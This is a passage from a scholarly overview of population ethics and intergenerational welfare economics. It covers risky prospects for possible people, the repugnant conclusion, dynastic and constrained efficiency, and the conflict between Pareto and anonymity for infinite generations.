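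Egalitarians may object that Together is better, because it never leaves one person worse off than the other. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, trace this example to Roger Myerson. Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, that the utilities in the theorem represent how people rank risks and may not measure how well a life goes. If they don't, the theorem still requires a sum, but perhaps of transformed welfare levels.

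### Prospects for someone who may never exist

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone has a prospect, but it is not obvious what a merely possible person's prospect is worth. For example, it is unclear how to compare a one-in-ten chance of a life at welfare level 100, and otherwise never existing, with a certain life at level 20.

| Way of valuing prospects | One-in-ten chance of 100 | Certain 20 | Better for the person |
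|---|---|---|---|
| Count non-existence as 0 | 10 | 20 | The certain life |
| Average only over cases where the person exists | 100 | 20 | The chance |
| Value only prospects of certain existence | Undefined | 20 | Neither |

Nebel (2019), in *An Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, argues against the third method with a case in which a person has a 0.99 chance of existing under each of two policies. If she exists, her welfare will be 100 under the first policy and −100 under the second. The first is surely better for her, even though she might not exist under either.

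Harsanyi favoured the second method, arguing that only people who exist can enjoy or suffer anything. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2016), in *Priority or equality for possible people?*, also give weight to a person's expected welfare conditional on existing, along with their final welfare. Used alone, the second method has terrible results for bad lives. It implies that existing for certain at welfare −99 is better for someone than a one-in-ten chance of existing at −100 and a nine-in-ten chance of never existing.

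Nebel shows that restricting the method to good lives isn't enough. The following example has two possible people and four equally likely states of the world.

| Policy | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Average for each person if they exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (19, ∅) | (∅, 19) | (1, ∅) | (∅, 1) | 10 |
| Second | (20, ∅) | (∅, 20) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 8 |

The first policy is better for both people by this method. But whichever state occurs, anyone who exists under the first policy would have been better off under the second.

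In *Utilitarianism With and Without Expected Utility*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) prove a version of Harsanyi's theorem in which a single ranking of individual prospects determines how society must rank policies, even when the population varies. If that individual ranking follows expected utility, society must maximise expected total utility.

### Dominance for people who are sure to exist

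Gustafsson and colleagues try to avoid the problem by comparing prospects only for people who are certain to exist. They don't assume that individuals or society care about expected values. They assume only that the ranking is transitive and satisfies six conditions, with all states equally likely:

- Completeness for certain outcomes.
- Anonymity for certain outcomes.
- Continuity for a fixed population.
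- A critical level exists for at least one population.
- Statewise dominance: a policy is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state, and better if its outcome is also better in some state.
- Dominance for sure individuals: suppose that each state contains the same people under both policies, and that anyone who exists in only some states has one fixed welfare level under both. If we can reorder the states of one policy so that everyone who is sure to exist is at least as well off in each state as under the other, the first policy is at least as good. If someone is also better off in some state, it is better.

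The last condition applies to the following choice, which again depends on a coin toss.

| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Bob 7 |
| Second | Ann 1, Bob 9 | Bob 1 |

The choice doesn't affect Ann. Bob has an even chance of 1 or 7 under the first policy and of 1 or 9 under the second, so the second is better. Someone who ranks policies by expected average welfare must disagree, because the expected average is 4 under the first policy and 3 under the second. An egalitarian might also prefer the first policy, since Ann and Bob are equal if the coin lands heads. But the condition is weaker than ex ante Pareto. It doesn't apply to Together and Apart, where we would have to swap heads and tails for only one person.

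The proof starts by showing that unaffected people make no difference. Suppose that outcome U is at least as good as V when a group W also exists, but that V is better than U when W doesn't exist. Consider three policies with two equally likely states:

| Policy | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f | U and W | U |
| g | V and W | U |
| h | U and W | V |

By statewise dominance, f is at least as good as g, and h is better than f, so h is better than g. But g and h differ only in which state has U and which has V. If U and V contain the same people, the last condition implies that g and h are equally good, which contradicts h being better than g.

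Once unaffected people make no difference, Blackorby and colleagues' earlier theorem implies that we must rank certain outcomes by a critical-level sum, possibly of transformed welfare. The final step extends this to risk. Suppose two people would live at 3 and 5 if a coin lands heads, and two others at 4 and 2 if it lands tails. Adding people at the critical level c changes nothing, so we can add the second pair to heads at c. They are now sure to exist, and we can swap their two states:

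- Heads (3, 5, c, c), tails (∅, ∅, 4, 2)
- Heads (3, 5, 4, 2), tails (∅, ∅, c, c)

Everyone who isn't at the critical level now exists in the same state, where we can add up their welfare. We can rewrite any policy in this way, so we must rank policies by the expected value of the critical-level sum. Ranking by expected total welfare is the special case in which the critical level c is 0 and welfare isn't transformed.

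However, the first step has a gap. If V contains someone who isn't in U, that person exists in state 1 under g and in state 2 under h, so the last condition doesn't apply. This matters because other rankings satisfy all six conditions, such as ranking policies by the expected value of total welfare minus the square of the number of people. That ranking's critical level is 3 when one person exists and 5 when two do. The conditions do exclude average welfare, but a single critical level requires a stronger principle that also compares policies under which people exist in different states.

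Critics could also reject the conditions themselves. Egalitarians would reject dominance for sure individuals, and anyone who believes in a critical range would reject completeness. Gustafsson and colleagues defend completeness partly by arguing that, without it, limiting climate change might not be better than letting temperatures rise, because different people would exist in each case. But a critical range leaves outcomes incomparable only when they contain different numbers of people, and not always even then.

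### Incomplete rankings under risk

Lederman and colleagues consider rankings that need not be complete when populations differ in size. A ranking may use several value functions, and one policy is at least as good as another only if its expected value is at least as high on all of them. They also assume Personal Good, which applies when each possible person is as likely to exist under one policy as under the other. If everyone also has the same chances of each welfare level given that they exist, the policies are equally good. If some people have better chances under one policy and everyone else has the same chances under both, that policy is better.

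Personal Good applies even when people exist in different states under the two policies, so it excludes the ranking that subtracts the square of the population. If we add strong Pareto, continuity, anonymity and completeness for a fixed population, the only rankings left are critical-level sums with a set of values for c. Average welfare, Ng's formula and rank-discounting can't be among the value functions. These conditions also exclude Bossert and colleagues' constant threshold, because copying two populations can change how it ranks them.

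The set of critical levels could include every number, in which case no two populations of different sizes are comparable. Lederman and colleagues give an example that makes this hard to accept. Everyone who exists would be at welfare level 2 under one policy and at level 1 under another, but the first policy makes one person very slightly more likely to exist. With an unlimited set of critical levels, that difference in probability makes the policies incomparable.

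Under a further principle, Negative Dominance, one policy is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is at least as good as some possible outcome of the other. Adding this principle reduces the critical range to a single level. To see why, suppose the range is from 0 to 10.

| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | (5, 6, 6) | (5, ∅, ∅) |
| Second | (5, 5, ∅) | (5, ∅, 5) |

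Under both policies, the first person certainly exists and the other two each have an even chance of existing. If those two exist, they have welfare 6 under the first policy and 5 under the second, so Personal Good implies that the first policy is better. But the first policy results in either three people or one, while the second always results in two, and each possible outcome of the first is incomparable with each possible outcome of the second. For example, the value of (5, 6, 6) minus that of (5, 5, ∅) is 7 − c, which is positive for some values of c in the range and negative for others. Negative Dominance therefore implies that the first policy is not better.

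The earlier argument about the artist and the banker relies on the same principle, and Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, use it against many other kinds of incompleteness. Lederman and colleagues think that without Negative Dominance it is hard to explain how a policy could be better when none of its outcomes is at least as good as any outcome of the alternative. In this example, though, it is easy to explain, because two people have better prospects and nobody has worse ones. Someone who believes in a critical range can therefore reject Negative Dominance.

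### The repugnant conclusion in one person's gamble

Nebel uses prospects to give a new argument for the repugnant conclusion. A couple can conceive a child, Sally, in one of three ways. I'll use a chance of one in a thousand, but Nebel's argument also works with any smaller chance.

| Prospect | One chance in 1,000 | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 100 | ∅ |
| Mixed | 110 | 1 |
| Safe | 2 | 2 |

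Mixed seems better for Sally than Long shot. If she would exist under Long shot, she is better off under Mixed, and if she wouldn't, Mixed gives her a life worth living. Nebel calls this reasoning the probable addition principle. Safe seems better for her than Mixed, because a tiny chance of a wonderful life isn't worth a nearly certain drop from 2 to 1. So Safe is better for Sally than Long shot. Many people would probably accept this conclusion, which isn't repugnant in itself.

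Now suppose there are 1,000 possible people. Under one policy, a lottery selects one of them to live at welfare level 100, and the rest never exist. Under another, all 1,000 live at level 2.

- Each person has Long shot under the lottery and Safe under the other policy. By ex ante Pareto, the second policy is better.
- Every possible result of the lottery contains one person at 100. These results are equally good, so the lottery is as good as any one of them for certain.
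- So 1,000 people at 2 are better than one person at 100.

The same reasoning implies that ten trillion people at welfare level 2 are better than ten billion at 100. Nebel needs ex ante Pareto only for policies that give everyone the same chances and leave everyone who exists equally well off, so the egalitarian objection to Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply.

People who deny that existence can be better for someone than never existing will probably reject the probable addition principle. They can't defend it by saying that Mixed is better in one state and worse in none, because that reasoning leads to a version of Temkin's cycle with three states of the world in place of three people. But Nebel gives another argument for the principle, or at least for a version strong enough to produce the paradox.

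| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 100 | 100 | ∅ |
| Gamble | 110 | −1 | ∅ |
| Mixed | 110 | 110 | 1 |

If state 2 is unlikely enough compared with state 1, Gamble is better for Sally than Long shot. Mixed is better than Gamble because they are the same in state 1, and in the other states Sally has a good life under Mixed but a bad life or none under Gamble. So Mixed is better than Long shot, even though no step assumes that a good life is better than never existing.

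Francis (2023), in *Intrapersonal arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion*, agrees that the probable addition principle is the most controversial premise, but derives the conclusion about Sally from a weaker one. This weaker premise is that some chance of a good life is better for a person than some chance of a bad life, if they would otherwise not exist. Francis concludes that anyone who wants to avoid the repugnant conclusion should give up ex ante Pareto instead.

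*Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* (2021) offers a reason to do so. Some people think we should treat very small probabilities as zero. Each person's chance in the lottery may then count as zero, although somebody is certain to live at 100, so the lottery can be worse for each person without being worse overall. This reply works only if the chance has to be tiny before Safe becomes better than Long shot. If one in a thousand is small enough for Safe to be better but too large to ignore, the argument still succeeds.

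A positive critical level also conflicts with Nebel's use of ex ante Pareto. If the critical level c is 10, subtracting it from each person's welfare gives a total of 90 for one person at 100 and −8,000 for 1,000 people at 2. The lottery is therefore better overall even if it is worse for everyone in it. Gustafsson and colleagues' conditions allow this because they never involve comparing prospects for people who might not exist.

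### Two descriptions of the same children

Ex ante Pareto also assumes that each person has only one prospect under a given policy. Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, argues that a person's prospects can depend on how we describe that person. A later paper, *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, illustrates this with two patients and one dose of medicine. The same problem arises with unborn twins.

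Suppose both twins will need the medicine at birth. A full dose gives a twin a welfare level of 10, half a dose gives 4 and no dose gives 0. The doctor can give the full dose to whichever twin is born first, or half a dose to each. The scan shows one twin on the left and the other on the right, and each is equally likely to be born first.

| Policy | Left twin | Right twin | Firstborn | Second-born |
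|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dose to the firstborn | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Half a dose each | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Giving the full dose to the firstborn is better for both twins if we describe them by their position, but better for one and worse for the other if we describe them by birth order. The two children and the doctor's information are the same under both descriptions.

Mahtani sees no neutral way to choose the more natural description. We can use any uncertainty to generate new descriptions, such as "the left twin if a hidden coin landed heads, and otherwise the right twin". A privileged description is even harder to find for children not yet conceived, since we can refer to them only by describing them.

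One solution is to call a policy better if it is better for everyone under at least one set of descriptions. Mahtani shows that this amounts to maximising expected total welfare in nearly every case, because we can find descriptions that divide the expected total equally. The alternative, which Mahtani prefers, is to require that the policy be better for everyone under every set of descriptions. This makes the principle much weaker. It still applies when everyone is in the same situation, but a gamble that improves one person's prospects and affects nobody else can fail the test, because it may be worse for someone under another description. Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, objects that this version would hinder the use of lotteries to allocate things fairly. If we describe people as "the winner" and "the loser", a lottery looks no fairer than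 simply giving the prize to one of them.

Mahtani's definitions cover only a fixed population, but if we extend the stricter reading to possible people, it blocks Nebel's argument. One of the 1,000 people is the person the lottery would select. Described that way, this person would certainly have 100 under the lottery but only 2 under the second policy, so the second policy isn't better for everyone. Personal Good has the same problem, since it also assumes we can track a possible person from one state to another. Lederman and colleagues accept that someone who denies this assumption can avoid their result.

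### An uncertain number of people

Harsanyi also defended utilitarianism with a thought experiment, usually called the original position, in which you choose between societies without knowing who you will be. If you have an equal chance of being any of the people in a society, your expected welfare is the average. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, extend this to cases in which you might not exist. A larger population then gives you a better chance of existing. If there are 1,000 possible people, a society of ten people with welfare 50 gives you a one-in-a-hundred chance of 50, so your expected welfare is 0.5. A society of twenty people with welfare 30 gives you a one-in-fifty chance of 30, so your expected welfare is 0.6. The second society has a lower average but a higher total. In general, maximising your expected welfare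 means maximising expected total welfare.

This depends on counting non-existence as 0. If you considered only the cases in which you exist, as Harsanyi did, you would choose the society with the higher average welfare. The thought experiment shows what follows from each way of treating non-existence, but it doesn't settle which is right.

If there is no limit on how long humanity might last, expected total welfare could be infinite. Chichilnisky and colleagues therefore assume that the expected number of people who will ever live is finite, and that there are upper and lower limits to how well a life can go. On these assumptions, maximising expected total welfare weights each future generation by the probability that it will exist. They call this the extinction discounting rule, and it treats everyone who exists equally, whenever they live.

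If the risk of extinction is a constant r per year, the probability that humanity survives for t years is (1 − r)^t, so the discount factor is 1 − r per year.

| Years from now | Weight if r is 0.1% | Weight if r is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 37% |
| 500 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% |

The weights add up to 1/r, which is 1,000 years in the first case and 100 in the second. With a constant 100 million births a year and a risk of 0.1%, the expected number of future births is 100 billion. If births instead grow by 0.2% a year, the expected number is infinite, because births grow faster than the chance of survival falls. It is finite only if (1 + growth rate) × (1 − r) is below 1.

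Policy can also change the risk of extinction. Cutting it from 0.1% to 0.05% a year doubles the expected number of births to 200 billion. If everyone has a welfare level of 50, this doubles expected total welfare. But with a critical level of 60, each additional person subtracts 10 from the future's value, so reducing the risk would make the future worse.

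## Efficiency based on parents' preferences or on resources left behind

Most of the rankings discussed so far depend on what a possible person's existence is worth, either to that person or to the world. Two approaches avoid this question. One uses parents' preferences, and the other uses the resources that present people leave behind.

### Parents who care about their children

In a model published in 1989 by the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker, parents choose how many children to have and how much to leave them. A parent's welfare is

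U = u(c) + β n^(1−ε) U′

Here c is the parent's consumption, n is the number of children and U′ is the welfare of each child. The constants β and ε lie between 0 and 1, so each additional child adds less to the parent's welfare than the one before. Each child's welfare includes concern for their own children, and so on down the generations, so parents care about all their descendants.

Golosov and colleagues proved that market outcomes in this model are efficient, whether or not we count people who are never born. The argument resembles the standard one for a fixed population. Each family follows the plan its founder likes best among those it can afford. An outcome that was better for some founders and worse for none would cost more than the families' combined wealth, so the economy couldn't produce it. Apart from ties, every feasible alternative is therefore worse for at least one founder,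 so none can A-dominate or P-dominate the market outcome.

The theorem requires competitive markets and no externalities between families. Descendants must also want to carry out the founder's plan. In the Barro–Becker model they do, because each parent values a child's welfare as the child measures it. Finally, parents must be able to move resources both to and from their children.

Pérez-Nievas and colleagues adapt an example that we can use to see why this last condition matters. A parent has 100 units of goods. Raising a child costs 24 units, plus whatever the parent leaves the child to live on. The parent's welfare is the square root of their own consumption plus the square root of each child's consumption. The best plan for the parent is to consume 24 and have 19/12 children, or about 1.6, who each live on 24. (The model allows fractions of a child, which we can read as averages over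 many families.)

Now suppose each child will earn 15 as an adult. The parent would most like to have about 5.1 children who live on 9 each, taking the other 6 from each child's earnings. If children have a right to keep what they earn, the parent instead has about 3.8 children and leaves them nothing. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt showed that outcomes like this second one are A-inefficient. The parent would gain from having one more child who lived on 9 and handed over 6. The existing children would lose nothing, and the new child's welfare doesn't count under A-dominance. If non-existence counts as worse than any life, the change is also a P-improvement.

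It is strange to call an outcome inefficient because parents can't take their children's wages. Pérez-Nievas collects several results that make this judgment look worse. Limits on such transfers may help explain why richer countries have fewer children. If so, the countries with "inefficiently" low fertility would tend to be the rich ones. If parents value children only as consumption, the only efficient equilibrium has the first generation taking everything its children earn, and no further children are born. And if parents care about their descendants for only a limited number of generations, Pérez-Nievas and colleagues show that A-efficiency can require the economy to collapse in finite time, if we identify people by birth date and parents can time births freely.

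### Comparing one generation with another

In 2010 Conde-Ruiz, Giménez and Pérez-Nievas proposed a different standard, Millian efficiency, for symmetric outcomes, in which all members of a generation consume the same amount and have the same number of children. We compare a typical member of each generation in one outcome with a typical member of that generation in the other, whether or not they are the same person. A symmetric outcome is Millian efficient if no other feasible symmetric outcome is better for some generation and worse for none. The name comes from an older distinction in economics between "Millian" objectives, which ignore the size of a generation, and "Benthamite" ones, which give larger generations more weight.

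A Millian comparison doesn't depend on who the people are, so it can still rank outcomes in which different people would exist. If everyone in Clare's generation waited two months to conceive, the parents would be no worse off and the typical child would have 80 instead of 40, so waiting would be better. But a Millian comparison doesn't rank Depletion against Conservation, because the first group does better under Depletion and later people do worse.

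Cycles can't arise if every generation exists in every outcome, since each outcome is then a list of welfare levels for the same generations. They also can't arise if some outcomes end in early extinction. In a cycle, a generation that exists in every outcome could never lose, so its welfare would have to stay the same. Every generation in the outcome where humanity dies out first also exists in all the others, because a generation can't exist without the one before it. None of these generations gains or loses, so this outcome can't be better than the next one in the cycle. Temkin's cycle can't be built from generations, because it needs people who disappear and return while others remain.

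A drawback is that the number of people matters only through its effects on welfare. Suppose the founders have a welfare level of 50 whether the next generation contains a thousand people at 20 or ten people at 21. The second outcome is then better. The founders' welfare already reflects any preference they have about how many children to have, and the absence of the other 990 people does not in itself make the outcome worse.

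### Counting the unborn like their siblings

Limiting the comparison to symmetric outcomes may seem arbitrary. If we allow parents to treat their children differently, most Millian efficient outcomes are no longer A-efficient. In the version of the example where children earn nothing, suppose parents must leave each child at least 36. The best they can do is consume 25 and have 1.25 children each. There are then 60 children for every 48 parents.

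| For every 48 parents | Parents consume | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | 25 each | 60 at 36 |
| One more child | 24 each | 60 at 36 and 1 at 24 |

Each parent gives up one unit. Of the total, 24 units go to raising the extra child and 24 are for the child to live on. The parents gain very slightly, because they value another child a little more than the unit they lose. If we identify people by birth order, the other 60 children are unaffected, so the second outcome A-dominates the first.

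Pérez-Nievas and colleagues (2019) block this by assigning unborn children a value that depends on their living siblings. In the first outcome, the unborn child counts as having 36, like the others. Being born and living on 24 then counts as a loss, so the second outcome doesn't P-dominate the first. They prove that, under some technical conditions, a symmetric outcome is P-efficient in this sense if and only if it is Millian efficient. This is true whether birth order or birth date determines who someone is.

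Pérez-Nievas describes the assigned value as a social judgment about how well off an additional person must be for the addition not to make things worse, like the critical level in critical-level utilitarianism, rather than a measure of what non-existence is like for the child. But the required level is high in a rich family and low in a miserable one. If the existing children have a welfare of 36, adding a much-wanted child at 35 is not an improvement. If they are all at −50 and the value of non-existence is the welfare of the worst-off sibling, adding a child at −49 is an improvement. Pérez-Nievas's assumptions allow us to avoid the second result by never letting the value fall below the neutral level, but then we would again need to know where the neutral level is.

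The approach does give a better answer about wages. Pérez-Nievas's 2023 paper considers different distributions of rights between parents and children, and finds that many market outcomes are P-efficient even though parents would like to take some of their children's income. The main exception is when an economy accumulates too much capital. This can happen only if the limits on transfers bind permanently and, in the long run, raising a child costs no more than the present value of the child's future earnings. Otherwise, a government can reach an efficient outcome without reducing children's rights.

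An ordinary state pension scheme can still be inefficient, because workers' contributions pay for everyone who has retired. Parents who raise another child bear most of the cost, while nearly all of the child's contributions go to other people's pensions. Parents therefore have too few children, by the standards of both A-efficiency and this version of P-efficiency. Pérez-Nievas would solve this by making each person's pension depend on how many children they had.

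### Letting parents choose between number and quality

Efficiency leaves many outcomes unranked, but someone who wants a fuller ranking could use parents' preferences to decide how much population size matters. Hammond (1988) suggested something similar. He derived classical utilitarianism from conditions on consistent choice over time, a form of liberalism, and the assumption that distant ancestors are irrelevant. One can avoid the repugnant conclusion by denying that people have an interest in the circumstances of their own birth, but Hammond thought it better to recognise that potential parents have legitimate interests in the size of their families.

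The economist Paolo Piacquadio has developed this idea into a family of rankings. Piacquadio and Ho argued in *Intergenerational Population Ethics* that total utilitarianism gives population size too much weight and average utilitarianism too little. In *NE&EP Webinar on Monday, Sep. 8*, Eden and Piacquadio (2025) announced a version based on two main ideas. When there is equality, parents' preferences determine the trade-off between the number of children and how well they live. Otherwise, the ranking must balance respect for those preferences against equity between generations.

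To see how this differs from the usual formulas, suppose 100 parents can each have one child or two, and parents and children will all have the same standard of living.

| Outcome | People | Standard of living | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One child each | 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 10 |
| Two children each | 300 | 8 | 2,400 | 8 |

Two children each is better if we add up living standards, and one child each is better if we average them. Piacquadio's approach depends instead on which outcome the parents prefer. Two societies with the same resources could therefore have different best population sizes, only because people in one want larger families.

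The equality condition limits which choices parents' preferences can settle. Parents might most prefer to live at 14 and have two children at 5, but their preference wouldn't settle that choice, because the children would be worse off than the parents. They can choose a lower standard of living for their children only by accepting it for themselves. In the Barro–Becker model, by contrast, the founder's preferences also settle how much the children get.

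The rankings are recursive, which means that we can value the future from any generation onwards by combining how that generation fares with the value of everything after it. They generalise discounted utilitarianism, which has the formula

Wₜ = u(cₜ) + βWₜ₊₁

where cₜ is the consumption of generation t and β is a discount factor. A simple way to include fertility preferences, offered here only as an illustration, is to replace cₜ with eₜ, the standard of living that parents with one child would find just as good as their actual situation. If parents think that living at 8 with two children is as good as living at 11 with one, then eₜ is 11. When every generation lives equally well and has families of the same size, eₜ is the same for all of them, so the ranking agrees with the parents. When later generations live worse, their lower eₜ counts against the outcome.

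Whether this ranking avoids the repugnant conclusion depends on parents' preferences. If parents would always accept a slightly lower standard of living in exchange for another child, the ranking will favour ever larger and poorer populations. Most parents don't seem to have such preferences, but the ranking doesn't rule them out.

### Does this assume away conflict?

Sakamoto objects to dynastic models like Barro and Becker's because they usually give parents and children the same utility function and discount rate, and reduce what people care about to a single stream of consumption. These assumptions leave few conflicts for a Pareto principle to deal with. Sakamoto therefore thinks that proving such a model has efficient outcomes could hardly be further from the spirit of Pareto, which is to respect people's different preferences.

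The objection is strongest against Millian efficiency, which requires the members of a generation to be alike. If half of a generation would gain from a policy and the other half would lose, there is no typical member to consult. The objection is less accurate about parents and children. In the wage example, both apply the same square-root function to consumption, yet the parent wants the child to live on 9 and the child would rather keep 15. Efficient outcomes still exist, because any outcome that is uniquely best for a founder is efficient. Sakamoto is right that their existence shows very little, but identical preferences aren't the only reason.

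The objection applies less to Piacquadio's approach, because it doesn't require children to agree with their parents. It uses parents' preferences to settle one question and equity between generations to settle the rest. But some of the difficulty returns if parents disagree with each other, or if a policy changes what later parents want. Suppose one policy leads to a generation that prefers one child at 10, and another to a generation that prefers two children at 8. If each generation gets what it prefers, each outcome is better by the standards of the parents who live in it. This can't happen if all parents have the same preferences, as in the Barro–Becker setting that Piacquadio uses as an illustration.

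Equity between generations also requires comparing different people's standards of living. Piacquadio's approach, like the others in this section, works only if the existence of a first generation is taken as given.

### Constrained efficiency

Broome's approach gives parents no special role. He divides people into "present people", who exist in every possible outcome, and "future people", who exist in only some of them. For present people, he keeps the ordinary Pareto criterion based on preferences. For future people, he looks only at the goods available to them. In the simplest version, one outcome is better than another if:

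- some present people prefer it and none prefer the other, and
- future people together consume at least as much of every good.

We add up private goods such as rice across all future people. Each public good affects everyone, so we count it only once. Broome treats a reduction in greenhouse gas emissions as a public good.

This can't produce a cycle, because every improvement by this standard is also an ordinary Pareto improvement for present people, who are a fixed group. The resource condition can only remove some of these Pareto judgments. For example, it removes the verdict that Depletion is better than Conservation, because Depletion leaves later people fewer resources. But Conservation isn't better either, because it makes the first group worse off.

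The simple version misses the main inefficiency Broome wants to describe, which is that people today leave their successors plenty of buildings and machines along with a polluted atmosphere, when their successors would prefer fewer machines and cleaner air. *Appendix to ‘Efficiency and future generations’* therefore replaces the second condition with a constraint set, which contains all the bundles of goods that would be good enough for future people. A preference-based constraint set contains every bundle that we could divide among the future people in the original outcome without giving any of them something they like less than what they have in that outcome.

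Suppose 100 future people would have 10 units of private goods each, with emissions of 20. Each would be just as satisfied with 9 units if emissions were only 10. Leaving them 900 units and the lower emissions is therefore enough to keep them equally satisfied, and present people can invest 100 units less in ordinary capital. If cutting emissions takes 60 of those units, present people can divide the other 40 among themselves to consume, so no one now alive has to make a sacrifice.

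### What survives of the theory of externalities

The standard theory includes four results about externalities such as emissions. Broome shows that they survive to different degrees.

| Standard result | With constrained efficiency |
|---|---|
| An externality usually makes an outcome inefficient | Survives with any constraint set that includes all larger bundles, if some of the harm falls on present people |
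| There is an efficient outcome that dominates the inefficient one | Proved only for the simple version |
| If emitters pay the full cost of the harm, the outcome is efficient | Survives with a preference-based constraint set |
| Such a price, together with compensation, can lead to an efficient outcome that dominates the original | Survives with a preference-based constraint set, if such an outcome exists and there are no economies of scale or similar complications |

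The first result still holds because some present people can pay others to emit less, which leaves future people with the same private goods and a cleaner atmosphere. It holds only "usually" because there are exceptions, such as pollution that comes in large units, where removing the last unit would cost more than the harm it does. The second result is harder to extend because a series of improvements might approach an efficient outcome without ever reaching it, though Broome thinks getting as close as we like is good enough in practice.

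The appendix also contains a theorem that clarifies the preference-based version. If present people can consume more whenever future people consume less, an outcome is constrained efficient exactly when it would be Pareto efficient if we could reallocate goods without changing who is born. This is why the third and fourth results carry over almost unchanged. It also means that the standard depends on the preferences of the people who exist in the outcome we are assessing, not those who would exist after a change. In practice, we can only use what we now expect those preferences to be.

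### More people, same resources

Constrained efficiency has a serious weakness because its condition on resources applies to the total, and a policy can change how many people share that total. Suppose a cut in emissions benefits present people and still leaves 1,000 units of private goods to future people, but also doubles the future population. Suppose too that the lower emissions are worth one unit of private goods to each person.

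| | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Future people | 100 | 200 |
| Private goods for all of them | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Private goods per person | 10 | 5 |
| Benefit of lower emissions per person | 0 | 1 |
| Standard of living | 10 | 6 |

The cut is an improvement even by the simple version of Broome's standard, because present people gain and future people together have as much of everything. But everyone in the future is worse off than anyone in the future would have been without the cut. Broome accepts that this could be a severe objection. He can still say that present people can deal with climate change without making a sacrifice, and can leave resources at least as useful as before, but he can't promise that future people will be at least as well off.

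Whether the larger population makes the outcome worse overall depends on how we combine people's welfare. If we treat the standard of living as welfare, future people's total rises from 1,000 to 1,200, but their average falls from 10 to 6. If we subtract a critical level of 5 from each person's welfare before adding, the total falls from 500 to 200.

Millian efficiency gives a different answer, since a typical member of the future generation has 6 instead of 10. The two standards can also disagree in the other direction. If present people left 900 units to only 50 future people, with emissions unchanged, each would have 18 instead of 10. That is a Millian improvement if present people also gain, but it fails Broome's test because 900 units are not enough to give the original 100 people 10 each.

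We could instead require that resources per person don't fall. This would still avoid cycles, because present people would have to gain. But whether a cut in emissions was an improvement would then depend on how it affected the birth rate, and an externality would no longer imply that a better outcome was available.

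## Infinitely many generations

Many economic models treat the future as an endless sequence of generations. In these models, Pareto conflicts with equal treatment even when our choices don't affect who exists. For simplicity, suppose that each generation contains one person and that the same people exist whatever we do. A stream is then an infinite list of welfare levels, one for each generation.

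### A gain that changes nothing

Take a stream in which levels 1 and 0 alternate forever, and raise the second generation from 0 to 1:

- Before: (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)
- After: (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)

One generation gains and nobody loses, so After is better by strong Pareto. But both streams contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so we can match the first 1 in Before with the first 1 in After, the second with the second, and so on, and do the same with the 0s. After is therefore a rearrangement of Before. Full anonymity is the principle that rearranging a stream never changes how good it is, so it implies the two are equally good. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, credit this conflict to a 1995 article by Van Liedekerke.

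The conflict also makes Suppes dominance, which matches different people one for one, inconsistent for infinite populations, though it can't produce a cycle among finite ones. Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2020) point out in *Treating future people impartially implies avoiding future lives with low well-being* that under this matching, (1, 0, 1, 0, …) is both better and worse than itself.

Weak Pareto fares no better. Suppose exactly one generation lives at each whole number, positive, negative or zero. If every generation gains one unit, there is still exactly one generation at each whole number. Everyone is better off, yet the pattern is the same. One might object that welfare can't be unlimited, but the problem remains if all levels lie between 0 and 1. Asheim and colleagues adapt an example by Fleurbaey and Michel:

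- (2/3, 1/3, 3/4, 1/4, 4/5, 1/5, …)
- (3/4, 2/3, 4/5, 1/3, 5/6, 1/4, …)

Both streams contain the same numbers, once each, but every generation has more in the second.

### Finite rearrangements

An obvious response is to weaken anonymity to finite anonymity, which requires two streams to be equally good only when we can turn one into the other by rearranging finitely many entries. Finite anonymity still treats any two generations equally, so (5, 1, 3, 3, …) is as good as (1, 5, 3, 3, …), whereas discounting would favour the first.

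Finite anonymity doesn't conflict with strong Pareto. A finite rearrangement leaves every generation after some date in place, so it doesn't change the number of 1s up to that date. But After has one more 1 than Before up to any date from the second generation on, so no finite rearrangement turns one into the other.

The economist Peter Diamond found in 1965 that this still isn't enough for a well-behaved ranking. He assumed that welfare can take any value from 0 to 1, as Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti explain in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020), and showed that no complete and transitive ranking then satisfies finite anonymity, strong Pareto and a continuity condition. Continuity means that if every stream in a sequence is at least as good as X, and the sequence approaches a limit, then the limit is also at least as good as X. The same must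 hold for "at most as good". A sequence approaches a limit if the largest difference between any generation's welfare in the stream and in the limit shrinks to zero.

This kind of continuity is demanding because lowering every generation's welfare by 0.001 counts as a tiny change, although the losses add up to infinity. Following Svensson, *Infinite Population Utilitarian Criteria* (Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber 2022) instead counts two streams as close only if the sum of all the differences between them is small.

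In 1980 Svensson proved that a complete ranking satisfying finite anonymity and strong Pareto exists. We can start with a partial ranking that places one stream above another if some finite rearrangement of the first is better by strong Pareto. This ranking is transitive but leaves many pairs unranked. Szpilrajn's lemma then guarantees that some complete ranking agrees with it. But the proof of the lemma relies on the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many choices without a rule for making them. So Svensson's proof shows that a complete ranking exists but does not specify how it ranks the pairs that the partial ranking leaves unranked.

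### Why no function works

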